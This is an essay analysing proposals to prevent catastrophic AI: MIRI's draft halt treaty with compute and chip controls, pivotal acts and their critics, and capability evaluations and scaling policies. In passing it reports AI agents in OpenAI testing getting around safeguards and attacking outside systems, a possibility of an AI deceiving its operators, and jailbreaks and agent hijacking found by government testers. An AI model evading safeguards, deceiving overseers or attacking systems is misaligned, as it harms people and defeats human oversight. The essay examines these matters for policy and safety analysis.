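If a company plans to train a model with 3×10^23 FLOP, it must first give the Technical Body its code, an estimate of the computation and supervised access to all its training data. American and Chinese inspectors come to the site and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training starts, and the agreement doesn't require an inspector to give a reason for refusing. During training, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if it finds worrying abilities. It can also test the finished model. If the company instead spent the same 3×10^23 FLOP on improving a model that existed before the agreement, it would exceed the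 limit for post-training, which is lower.

The draft agreement prohibits a company from training a model with 3×10^24 FLOP, the amount DeepSeek used in 2024, unless the Technical Body grants an exemption. It can do so for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars, but the United States or China can veto the exemption. If the company trains the model anyway, its government has to stop the run. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A run no larger than DeepSeek's could therefore become part of a case for sanctions or, eventually, an attack, although the draft requires any use of force to be necessary and proportionate.

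### Finding and watching the chips

Limits on training are useful only if governments can detect violations. Software is easy to hide, so the draft controls the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. An earlier draft that Scher described in August 2025 set the limit at eight, and the paper says the limit might have to return to eight.

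The 16-chip limit is a compromise, since a lower limit would be harder to enforce and a higher one would let people train larger models in secret. With 16 chips, an illegal run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years, which Scher and colleagues call somewhat impractical. The limit fits the rule on post-training less well, because someone with 16 H100s, which the draft doesn't require them to declare, could exceed the post-training threshold in about ten weeks.

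Governments would start with the largest clusters, monitoring those above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Smaller ones would take up to two years. This schedule doesn't match the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and move it to a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move.

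Large data centres are easy to find because they use as much electricity as a town or small city and their power lines are visible in satellite images. To find smaller ones, officials would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and rewards for people who hand in their chips. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

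New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Scher guessed that about three factories produce almost all the main processors for AI. But China is developing its own supply chain, so new chips may become harder to track. Under the draft, a factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.

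Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use or repeat a sample of the reported work. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would make large training runs inefficient while people could still use existing models. If inspectors cannot verify what a facility is doing, it has to switch its chips off. Scher acknowledged that such verification is at an early stage. The draft also allows less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

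### Better algorithms and restricted research

The limits would lose their effect if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without breaking the agreement's rules. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and would consider wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress.

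For this reason the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research on methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training over many sites, and better AI chips. The Technical Body would classify each topic as controlled research, which it would monitor, or prohibited research, which members may not fund, publish or teach. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

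Enforcement of the research ban would focus on people. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred of them are critical to building frontier models. Officials could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in companies that used to do AI research. Whistleblowers would receive asylum. But a group looking for an entirely new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. In his talk, Scher named verifying the research ban as one of the plan's weak points. Testing medium-sized legal models would at least show whether they were becoming more capable for the same amount of computation. If they were, the Technical Body could lower the limits.

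The restrictions would also affect a lot of harmless work. The paper says its definition of AI may be too broad, and the ban could extend to any approach that seems likely to lead to superintelligence, including simulations of the brain. The boundary between applied and general research would cause disputes, because a better way to train a medical model might also improve a general one. In the United States, a ban on publishing would face a constitutional challenge. The closest precedent is a law under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive* magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on this law.

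Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that AI improves through both computation and algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. This is convincing for a halt that may last decades, but less so for a short one. At the usual rate, two years of better algorithms would cut the computation needed for training to a ninth, and governments could make up for this by setting the computation limits nine times lower at the start. Much of the ban's breadth therefore comes from how long Scher and colleagues expect alignment to take.

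A ban on human researchers might also come too late. Scher warned that once AI systems do most AI research, inspectors will have to find out how people are using existing models, which is much harder than detecting a training run. In August 2025 the authors thought existing models were not obviously capable of doing that research. In September 2026, according to The Indian Express, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, pointed to early signs that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The paper's claim that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" applied to 2025. An agreement signed now would probably also need stricter controls on how existing models are used.

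### Hidden chips and distributed training

Scher worries that the American and Chinese governments might each set some chips aside before inspectors arrived and recruit some of their best scientists for a secret project. A year's warning would make this easier. The paper estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. It proposes combining many sources of information to detect such projects. Even a secret project probably bought its chips from a company that keeps records, and it needs staff who might talk.

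With a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, which inspectors might miss, a government could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in about four months. GPT-4 passed around that level in 2023, so the result would be outdated if the government used the methods of that time. With 10,000 H100s it could reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time, but intelligence services would be more likely to find the site. A small hidden cluster is therefore most dangerous if the research ban also fails, because a government with both secret chips and secret algorithms could do much more than one with either alone.

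Someone could also divide a large training run among many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. The draft prohibits this by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. Slow connections between sites now make such training inefficient, and the draft bans research that would make it more efficient. Scher asked whether restricting connections would still work if distributed training improved, but did not answer the question.

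### Enforcement by force

When one member accuses another of a violation, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council can then order more monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions. If everything else fails, or there is no time to try it, any member may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The member taking action must name its targets publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat is over. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

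These rules also apply to attacks on states outside the agreement, although those states have promised nothing and may well retaliate. The precedents in the paper include the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. An attack on a country that has them could start the kind of war that a halt is also supposed to make less likely.

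MIRI replies that states which understood the danger of superintelligence might attack each other even without a treaty, and that the draft treaty gives them alternatives and sets limits. Scher and colleagues add that stating the consequences openly strengthens deterrence. The Council reviews every attack afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each block a ruling against itself. Whether the risk of war is worth taking depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Scher and colleagues compare an outsider creating a single superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange, and a person who agrees might accept a considerable risk of a smaller war to prevent it. Someone who thinks most AI projects would end acceptably should be much less willing to bomb one.

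The same difference affects whether states would cheat. Scher points out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill the people who built it. A government that expects its superintelligence to be misaligned has little reason to build one in secret, but a government that thinks its own scientists can align it would expect to gain an advantage over rivals that keep the agreement. So the agreement is most stable if the governments signing it share the default-catastrophe view, at least about AI built with present methods.

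Another objection is that monitoring chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The authors accept that governments could abuse these powers but think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This reply assumes that alignment succeeds, which MIRI considers unlikely, so it should be more persuasive to people who expect alignment to succeed than to MIRI's own supporters.

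### Withdrawal, collapse and the end of the halt

A member can leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even then, other states may attack it if it works towards superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that such rules can fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

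If the United States or China expelled the inspectors, it could resume training immediately, because the draft leaves the chips in place. With 100,000 H100s, it would need less than three hours to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 12 days to reach 10^26. Other countries would have little time to do anything but start their own projects, and the new race might be faster than the one the halt interrupted. To limit this danger, the draft would ban research on better chips and let the Council cap chip production.

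Scher and colleagues considered stronger protection than their draft includes. If governments destroyed existing chips and closed the chip factories, a country might need ten years or more to rebuild, but people would lose the benefits of current AI, so they decided against it. They also left out switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips. They concede that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a rival's secret project and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

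The agreement has no end date. Its articles set no test for lifting the halt, but the commentary suggests some conditions. Researchers should have years of success in solving alignment problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. There should be strong controls on misuse, and a single, cautious development project under international supervision. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. The authors think all this could take decades.

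The first of these conditions may be difficult to meet during a halt. The paper says that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in very capable systems, and gives this as one reason to stop now. But researchers who aren't allowed to build such systems can't show that they have solved those problems. They would have to infer it from weaker models and theory, or leave the final test to the international project.

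Scher and colleagues grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer a long one because leaders could end it early if alignment turned out to be easier than expected. They disagree with people who think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Early systems may not be good enough for this, they argue, and better ones may be too dangerous to trust. They accept that relying on AI systems this way might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble.

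### Wider calls for a prohibition

Most public appeals for a ban are much less specific. The best known is the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the first signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, including five Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute's website has since shown what appears to be a total of 134,015 signatures.

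People can sign the statement without holding the default-catastrophe view. The announcement mentions lost jobs, lost freedoms and threats to national security before it mentions extinction. The statement would ban only superintelligence, whereas MIRI wants to stop general AI from advancing at all, with limits that some models had passed years earlier. But the statement makes public support a condition for lifting the ban, which the MIRI paper doesn't.

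Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made a fuller case for a ban in an essay for Persuasion in June 2026. He called an international prohibition "the only solution" because there is no foreseeable technical way to control superintelligence. Even if one scientist found a way, he argued, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then build a group of countries that check one another and use export controls and sanctions against outsiders. He thinks this has to happen soon because better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. By his count, more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the danger and called for binding limits.

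Miotti takes encouragement from nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. But as Scher and colleagues note, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired them despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI thinks an agreement on superintelligence would have to succeed every time. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, a September article for TIME, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning.

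In the same month, the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal told The Indian Express that regulation was not enough and called for "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". His demand is closer to MIRI's than to the Superintelligence Statement, since it would stop developers from building more powerful AI now, whether or not it was near superintelligence. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that goes further in another respect. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department of AI, though it couldn't stop anyone outside American jurisdiction.

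### Political support in late 2026

MIRI has always said that governments are not yet willing to sign its agreement, but that a crisis or near miss could quickly change this. By the autumn of 2026, several alarming incidents had occurred. In the most prominent, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around their safeguards and attacked outside computer systems. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then called for slower progress, but not a halt. According to The Indian Express, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected an industry-wide slowdown, and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and suggested that slowing down would help China.

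In November, activists in about twenty cities demanded a treaty between the United States and China to ban superintelligence, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. About a hundred people protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. One of them, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, said that if one company or country stopped alone, its competitors would get further ahead. The organisers timed the protests for the week before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen.

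The US and Chinese leaders didn't discuss a ban, as far as public reports show. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on superintelligence and said it couldn't wait until 2027.

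At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for less than a ban. He invited governments to begin talks on managing the risks of AI and said that the aim was not to stop innovation, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. MIRI doesn't expect countries to adopt its draft in one step. It suggests starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then sharing information and testing verification before any limits on training. The understanding between Trump and Xi resembles that first promise, but it is unwritten and doesn't limit the training of new models.

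## Pivotal acts and why most advocates moved away from them

A treaty works only if governments agree to it. Until about 2023, MIRI considered agreement so difficult to reach that it placed more hope in a pivotal act, an action by one actor that permanently prevents others from building catastrophic AI. Such an act would usually rely on powerful AI, which the actor would first have to learn to control.

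### What makes an act pivotal

Yudkowsky's own definition is broader. The *Pivotal act* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, applies the term to actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using the term for events that secure a win or make one far more likely.

The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad ones. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal. A card that slows the dealing by 1 percent isn't, nor is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, though that would be desirable. The definition is strict because researchers have a motive to stretch it. Someone with a grant for AI safety might prefer to write about an easier subject, such as robotic cars and unemployment,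 and then argue that unemployment worsens relations between countries and so makes an AI arms race harder to prevent.

A pivotal act can be nondestructive. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI with restricted abilities scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times human speed. In one week, the copies would have about 190 years of subjective time to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would have a large speed advantage over everyone else.

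A harsher and better-known example is Yudkowsky's usual one in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an AI that burns all the world's GPUs (the chips used to train AI). He wrote that he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power an act would need. He thinks every real candidate is too far outside accepted politics to propose. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term spread when MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and people mostly learned it from context without reading the definition. That may be partly why the destructive example came to represent the whole idea.

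### The argument for acting alone

Yudkowsky's reasoning in *AGI Ruin* has four steps:

1. Anyone who builds sufficiently powerful AI will probably destroy the world, unless they have solved alignment.
2. Several actors will soon be able to build it. Yudkowsky expected five others to reach that point within two years of the first.
3. These actors will not all agree to refrain, or their agreement will not last.
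4. The first group that can control such an AI must therefore use it to stop the others while there are still few of them.

According to this argument, building a safe AI is not enough. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

The case for acting alone depends mostly on expecting agreement to fail. Someone who accepts the danger and the number of actors, but expects governments to cooperate, should want a treaty instead. Yudkowsky doubted in 2022 that cooperation could be enough, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Even if all the powerful actors held back, he argued, weaker ones would build dangerous AI later. He allowed one exception, a complete worldwide stop to progress in both hardware and software. MIRI's draft treaty, which would limit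 chips and research, is an attempt at something close to such a stop.

The more likely people think catastrophe is, the more risk they will accept to prevent it. Suppose five developers each have an independent 50 percent chance of destroying the world. The chance that at least one does is 97 percent, so an act that stops all five is worth attempting even if it has a 40 percent chance of killing everyone. If each developer's chance is only 1 percent, the total is about 5 percent, and the same act would be about eight times as dangerous as the developers. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that carries out a pivotal task if its chance of killing more than a billion people were less than 50 percent. This is reasonable only for someone who already puts the chance of catastrophe near 97 percent.

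People who expect a few blockable paths therefore have little need for the conclusion. They can make each path less likely without taking control of everyone else's AI. Removing the largest path in the three-path world described earlier would be an excellent result, but it would hardly count as pivotal by Arbital's definition, because survival was already likely. A commenter on one of the criticisms discussed below asked why a leading project with safe AI couldn't simply protect people, for example by supplying vaccines against new viruses, deterring attackers and helping rivals make deals. The commenter later granted that attack is often easier than defence, and that a careful project might fall behind careless ones.

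### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch published the best-known criticism, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, in April 2022. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them probably will cause it. But he rejected the conclusion that the first group should use its AGI to shut the others down by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed it should, though he knew of no successful AI company that did.

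Critch argued that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company with this aim must hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and other institutions will not want to work with them. As the company grows and staff come and go, employees who question the plan will attract suspicion. If the team does obtain a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Competitors will hear about the plan from former employees and fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. The company causes this harm even if it never builds the AI it needs, whereas the plan helps only if everything goes right.

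Critch also found a gap in the argument for pivotal acts. A company close to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can show these to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. Critch still wanted humanity to have ways of forcibly disabling AI hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want the companies building AGI to plan them.

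One commenter replied that advocates of pivotal acts were much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading institutions such as the United Nations, and were not making a logical mistake. The commenter called this difference in outlook the biggest crux. The events of 2026 give each side some support. That year's incidents led two company heads to ask for slower progress, much as Critch might have hoped, but governments did not agree on a ban.

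In June 2022, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, in which many institutions would each carry out part of a large change. His example was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with devices that physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One state or company might design the devices, and others might install them in their own territory. Critch thought this approach would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because it would alarm fewer people.

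Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs because he wanted to be frank that such things are scary. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it was in the United States and the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia.

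These replies show that a coercive plan remains coercive when institutions share it. They are weaker against Critch's claims about companies, since he had said that his example needed many improvements and served only to show how several actors could share the work. A shared process is safer, as he claims, in that it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but it may also be slower, which would give other developers more time to cause one. How much this matters depends on how far behind those developers are.

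### An AI that is both powerful and trustworthy

A pivotal act also needs an AI that, on the default-catastrophe view, is very hard to build. Yudkowsky himself argues in *AGI Ruin* that there are no "pivotal weak acts". His reasoning is that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other AI project, and if people could stop those projects without a dangerous AI, they could do it now. The AI must therefore be able to kill everyone, and its design must keep it from doing so. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it safe.

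Developers also can't practise a pivotal act by letting an AI attempt lethal actions and correcting it afterwards, so they have to train it on safe tasks and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. They can't repeatedly try and fail to burn all GPUs either, because people will notice. Critch adds that the AI might be deceiving the team that orders the act.

Believing that catastrophe is the default makes a pivotal act seem necessary but also unlikely to work. Someone could still favor the act, since a small chance may be the best one available. Another commenter on Critch's first post suspected that many advocates expected the act to fail but thought regulation even less likely to succeed. The choice then depends on comparing two small probabilities. Suppose that a careful team has a 10 percent chance of aligning its AI, a 50 percent chance of getting there first and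 a 50 percent chance of carrying out the act. The plan succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, slightly better than a treaty with a 2 percent chance. If the team's chance of aligning its AI falls to 2 percent, the plan succeeds only 0.5 percent of the time, and the treaty, still at 2 percent, is four times as likely to succeed. A failed attempt may also be worse than a failed negotiation, because by then the team has built the kind of AI it feared.

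### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI's history is similar. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but he soon concluded that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality. According to MIRI, it then made alignment its main research subject. In December 2020, Soares wrote that a research effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for other plans.

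MIRI's 2024 Mission and Strategy Update explains why it turned to policy work. MIRI had previously put more hope in an "AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", a phrase that covers pivotal acts, because an international agreement was so obviously difficult. It changed its mind because it had lost more of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public was more receptive than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week in 2023. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

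Both reasons concern what would work, whereas Critch objected that planning such an act does harm. MIRI's change is therefore weak evidence that he persuaded it. MIRI revised its estimate of whether governments could agree, but it kept its belief that catastrophe is the default and its aim of ending the period in which any developer could cause it.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update. She wrote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that MIRI could achieve more by influencing company decision makers than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. No government had adopted a halt by late 2026, which is consistent with her doubt. A reader objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence about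 the problem. If so, the case for abandoning technical solutions loses much of its support.

MIRI's position nevertheless became more definite. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that communication and policy were its new top priority, but said it was hopeful about intergovernmental agreements only in relative terms. A month later, in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments act together internationally to suspend frontier research. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* then compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. It favoured building an "Off Switch" (the laws, institutions and technical means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere),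 followed by a halt.

MIRI (2025) planned to continue this work in 2026 by settling the details of a halt, talking to policymakers and helping other people raise the alarm. In a memo updated in October 2026, MIRI collected statements from the Chinese government and prominent figures to show that China has been willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. The memo addresses the old assumption that agreement will fail, though making a general statement is much easier for a government than letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

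Parts of the pivotal-act idea survive. The draft treaty would let its members bomb a data centre as a last resort, but governments would make that decision under published rules and would not need an aligned superhuman AI to carry it out. This is close to the emergency power that Critch accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares also still hope for something like Arbital's fifty researchers. According to the 2024 update, both think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first enhance human minds, for instance by uploading them. A halt would give people time to do this without first building a dangerous AI.

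### Plans for a decisive lead

Other writers want one project or group of states to get far ahead in AI, without calling this a pivotal act. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should build superintelligence in a government project and keep a healthy lead over China. The project could use part of that lead, perhaps six months, to work on alignment at the critical point. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a deal. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage, even a temporary one, by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries were also better off giving up the competition.

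Both plans repeat part of the argument for a pivotal act in assuming that rivals will not accept satisfactory terms while they think they can win, so one side must get ahead and then negotiate from strength. But Amodei's proposal is mainly a defence against authoritarian governments, and Aschenbrenner thought alignment was difficult but solvable. A lead is worth having only if the leader can probably control the AI it builds, so the plans appeal most to people who doubt that catastrophe is the default.

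Critch's point about rivals applies here too, and the stakes are higher, because a state that expects to lose permanently may not just hire faster but also steal the leader's models or attack its data centres. The lead may also be too short. If it is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, Aschenbrenner's extra alignment work could use up all of it.

A leader must also be willing to use its advantage. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Herd doubts that the first developers to control an AGI will have the nerve or the ability to prevent others from building their own. He expects rival humans to control several AGIs, and thinks they might see striking first as the least bad option. Scher and colleagues are willing for their agreement to give up the American lead because they think a lead in building an AI that nobody can control would not protect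 the country that held it.

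## Evaluations, capability thresholds and targeted safeguards

A halt and a pivotal act are meant to close every path to catastrophe at once. People with the specific-stories view usually begin with one path. Once they have described how an attack would unfold, they can look for a step that attackers can't manage today, test whether a new AI model would help with it, and add a safeguard if it would. Two tools come from this reasoning. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a step that a threat model requires. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply stated safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated capability.

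### Sorting dangers by who intends the harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind decides which paths to harm it will address, and distinguishes four kinds of risk. In misuse, a person tells an AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does something its developer doesn't want. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that needs repair. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with nobody at fault. The division depends mainly on who, if anyone, has bad intentions, because stopping a hostile user takes different measures from containing a hostile AI.

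The paper covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and gradual release, to deal with most mistakes. They leave out structural risks because these often require new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't create. But Christiano's first story, in which institutions chase whatever is easy to measure until nobody can correct them, is largely structural, and so is the race in Hobbhahn's scenario. Either could still happen even if a company followed the whole approach perfectly.

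The approach also assumes what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, which means that general ability will not jump far without a comparably large increase in computation or research effort. If that is right, developers can test each model, correct their errors and prepare for the next few steps up in scale, without needing safeguards that would hold against an arbitrarily powerful AI. Shah and colleagues leave any new risks from superintelligence to future work. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone can tell in advance which step will be the dangerous one, so in their view this approach postpones the main problem.

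### From threat model to safeguard

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes paths to catastrophe that start with a hazard, continue with an event that releases it and end with the consequences. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design. A malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a harmful agent, and many people fall ill. Chin found no credible claim that AI models had suggested a previously unknown way to make such a weapon. The concern is "uplift", meaning that AI makes a step on an existing path easier or opens it to more people.

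Uplift matters most for attackers who lack something the AI can supply. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow and prepare the spores. Few people have both. An AI that supplied the practical skill could greatly help a small group with money but little training. It would help a state weapons programme much less, because the programme already employs people with that skill.

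Testers next turn the missing step into tasks a model can attempt safely, such as answering expert questions or guiding a novice through harmless laboratory work. These tasks are proxies, because testers can't let a model help with a real attack. The developer then sets a threshold, the score above which misuse becomes plausible. Shah and colleagues recommend forecasting when a model will reach it, so the safeguards are ready in time.

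A model that scores well below the threshold needs no special safeguards because it lacks the ability to help an attacker. Once a model reaches the threshold, its developer has to show that attackers can't use the dangerous ability. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that look for signs of misuse), limit risky abilities to approved users and protect the model from theft. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be better, but Shah and colleagues report that researchers can't yet do it well and that it may damage useful abilities. Society can also prepare, for instance by fixing security flaws faster or getting better at containing epidemics. These measures work even against attackers who don't use AI, and they still help if a safeguard inside the model fails.

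A high refusal rate protects much less if nobody notices repeated attempts and closes the account. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 50 percent chance of managing every step of an attack except one, and a 2 percent chance of managing that one. Its attack then has a 1 percent chance of success. If a model's help raises the chance of managing the hard step to 40 percent, the attack's chance of success rises to 20 percent. With a safeguard that blocks nine requests in ten, that chance falls to about 3 percent if the group asks once. If the group can ask ten times, and each attempt is independent, it has a 65 percent chance of getting help at least once, and the attack's chance of success is about 13 percent.

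Existing safeguards have improved but remain imperfect. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology summarised two years of tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. With a later generation of models, they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. A determined group can easily spare several hours, so the delay helps mainly by giving monitors more time to notice the attempt.

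Testers can also underestimate an attack if they judge each flaw separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American government experts found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The experts at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time.

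### Promises to pause

Evaluations only reduce risk if developers act on the results. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it committed to stricter safeguards for more capable models and to a pause if its safeguards fell behind. A month later Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that people who call for a pause should say what would end it. An RSP does this in advance, because development stops when a model has a dangerous ability that the company can't yet handle and resumes when it can. He also argued that companies are more willing to promise to stop under future conditions than to stop today, and that governments could later turn these promises into law.

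Siméon Campos objected in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that these policies didn't specify how much risk was acceptable. In established risk management, a company estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and compares the result with a stated limit. A capability threshold leaves out these steps. In the invented example above, a developer could report that its model had crossed the threshold and that its safeguard blocked nine requests in ten, and the public still wouldn't know whether the remaining risk was 3 percent or 13 percent.

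On the default-catastrophe view, another reason for doubt is that an RSP allows development to continue until a test shows danger, so it is only as reliable as its tests. Scher's driver in the fog should brake now because he can't see the edge, whereas Hubinger's promises to brake when his instruments detect it. Hubinger's plan is better if the instruments work and the driver can stop in time.

After less than two and a half years, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and that company would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The new version relies instead on published safety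 roadmaps and risk reports.

Anthropic's argument is serious, and campaigners for a treaty make nearly the same one when they say that nobody can stop alone. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. One could fairly conclude that companies will keep a voluntary promise to pause only while it is easy to do so, which is a reason to prefer thresholds that bind every company by law. The change doesn't discredit the tests, since a government could attach its own consequences to the same results.

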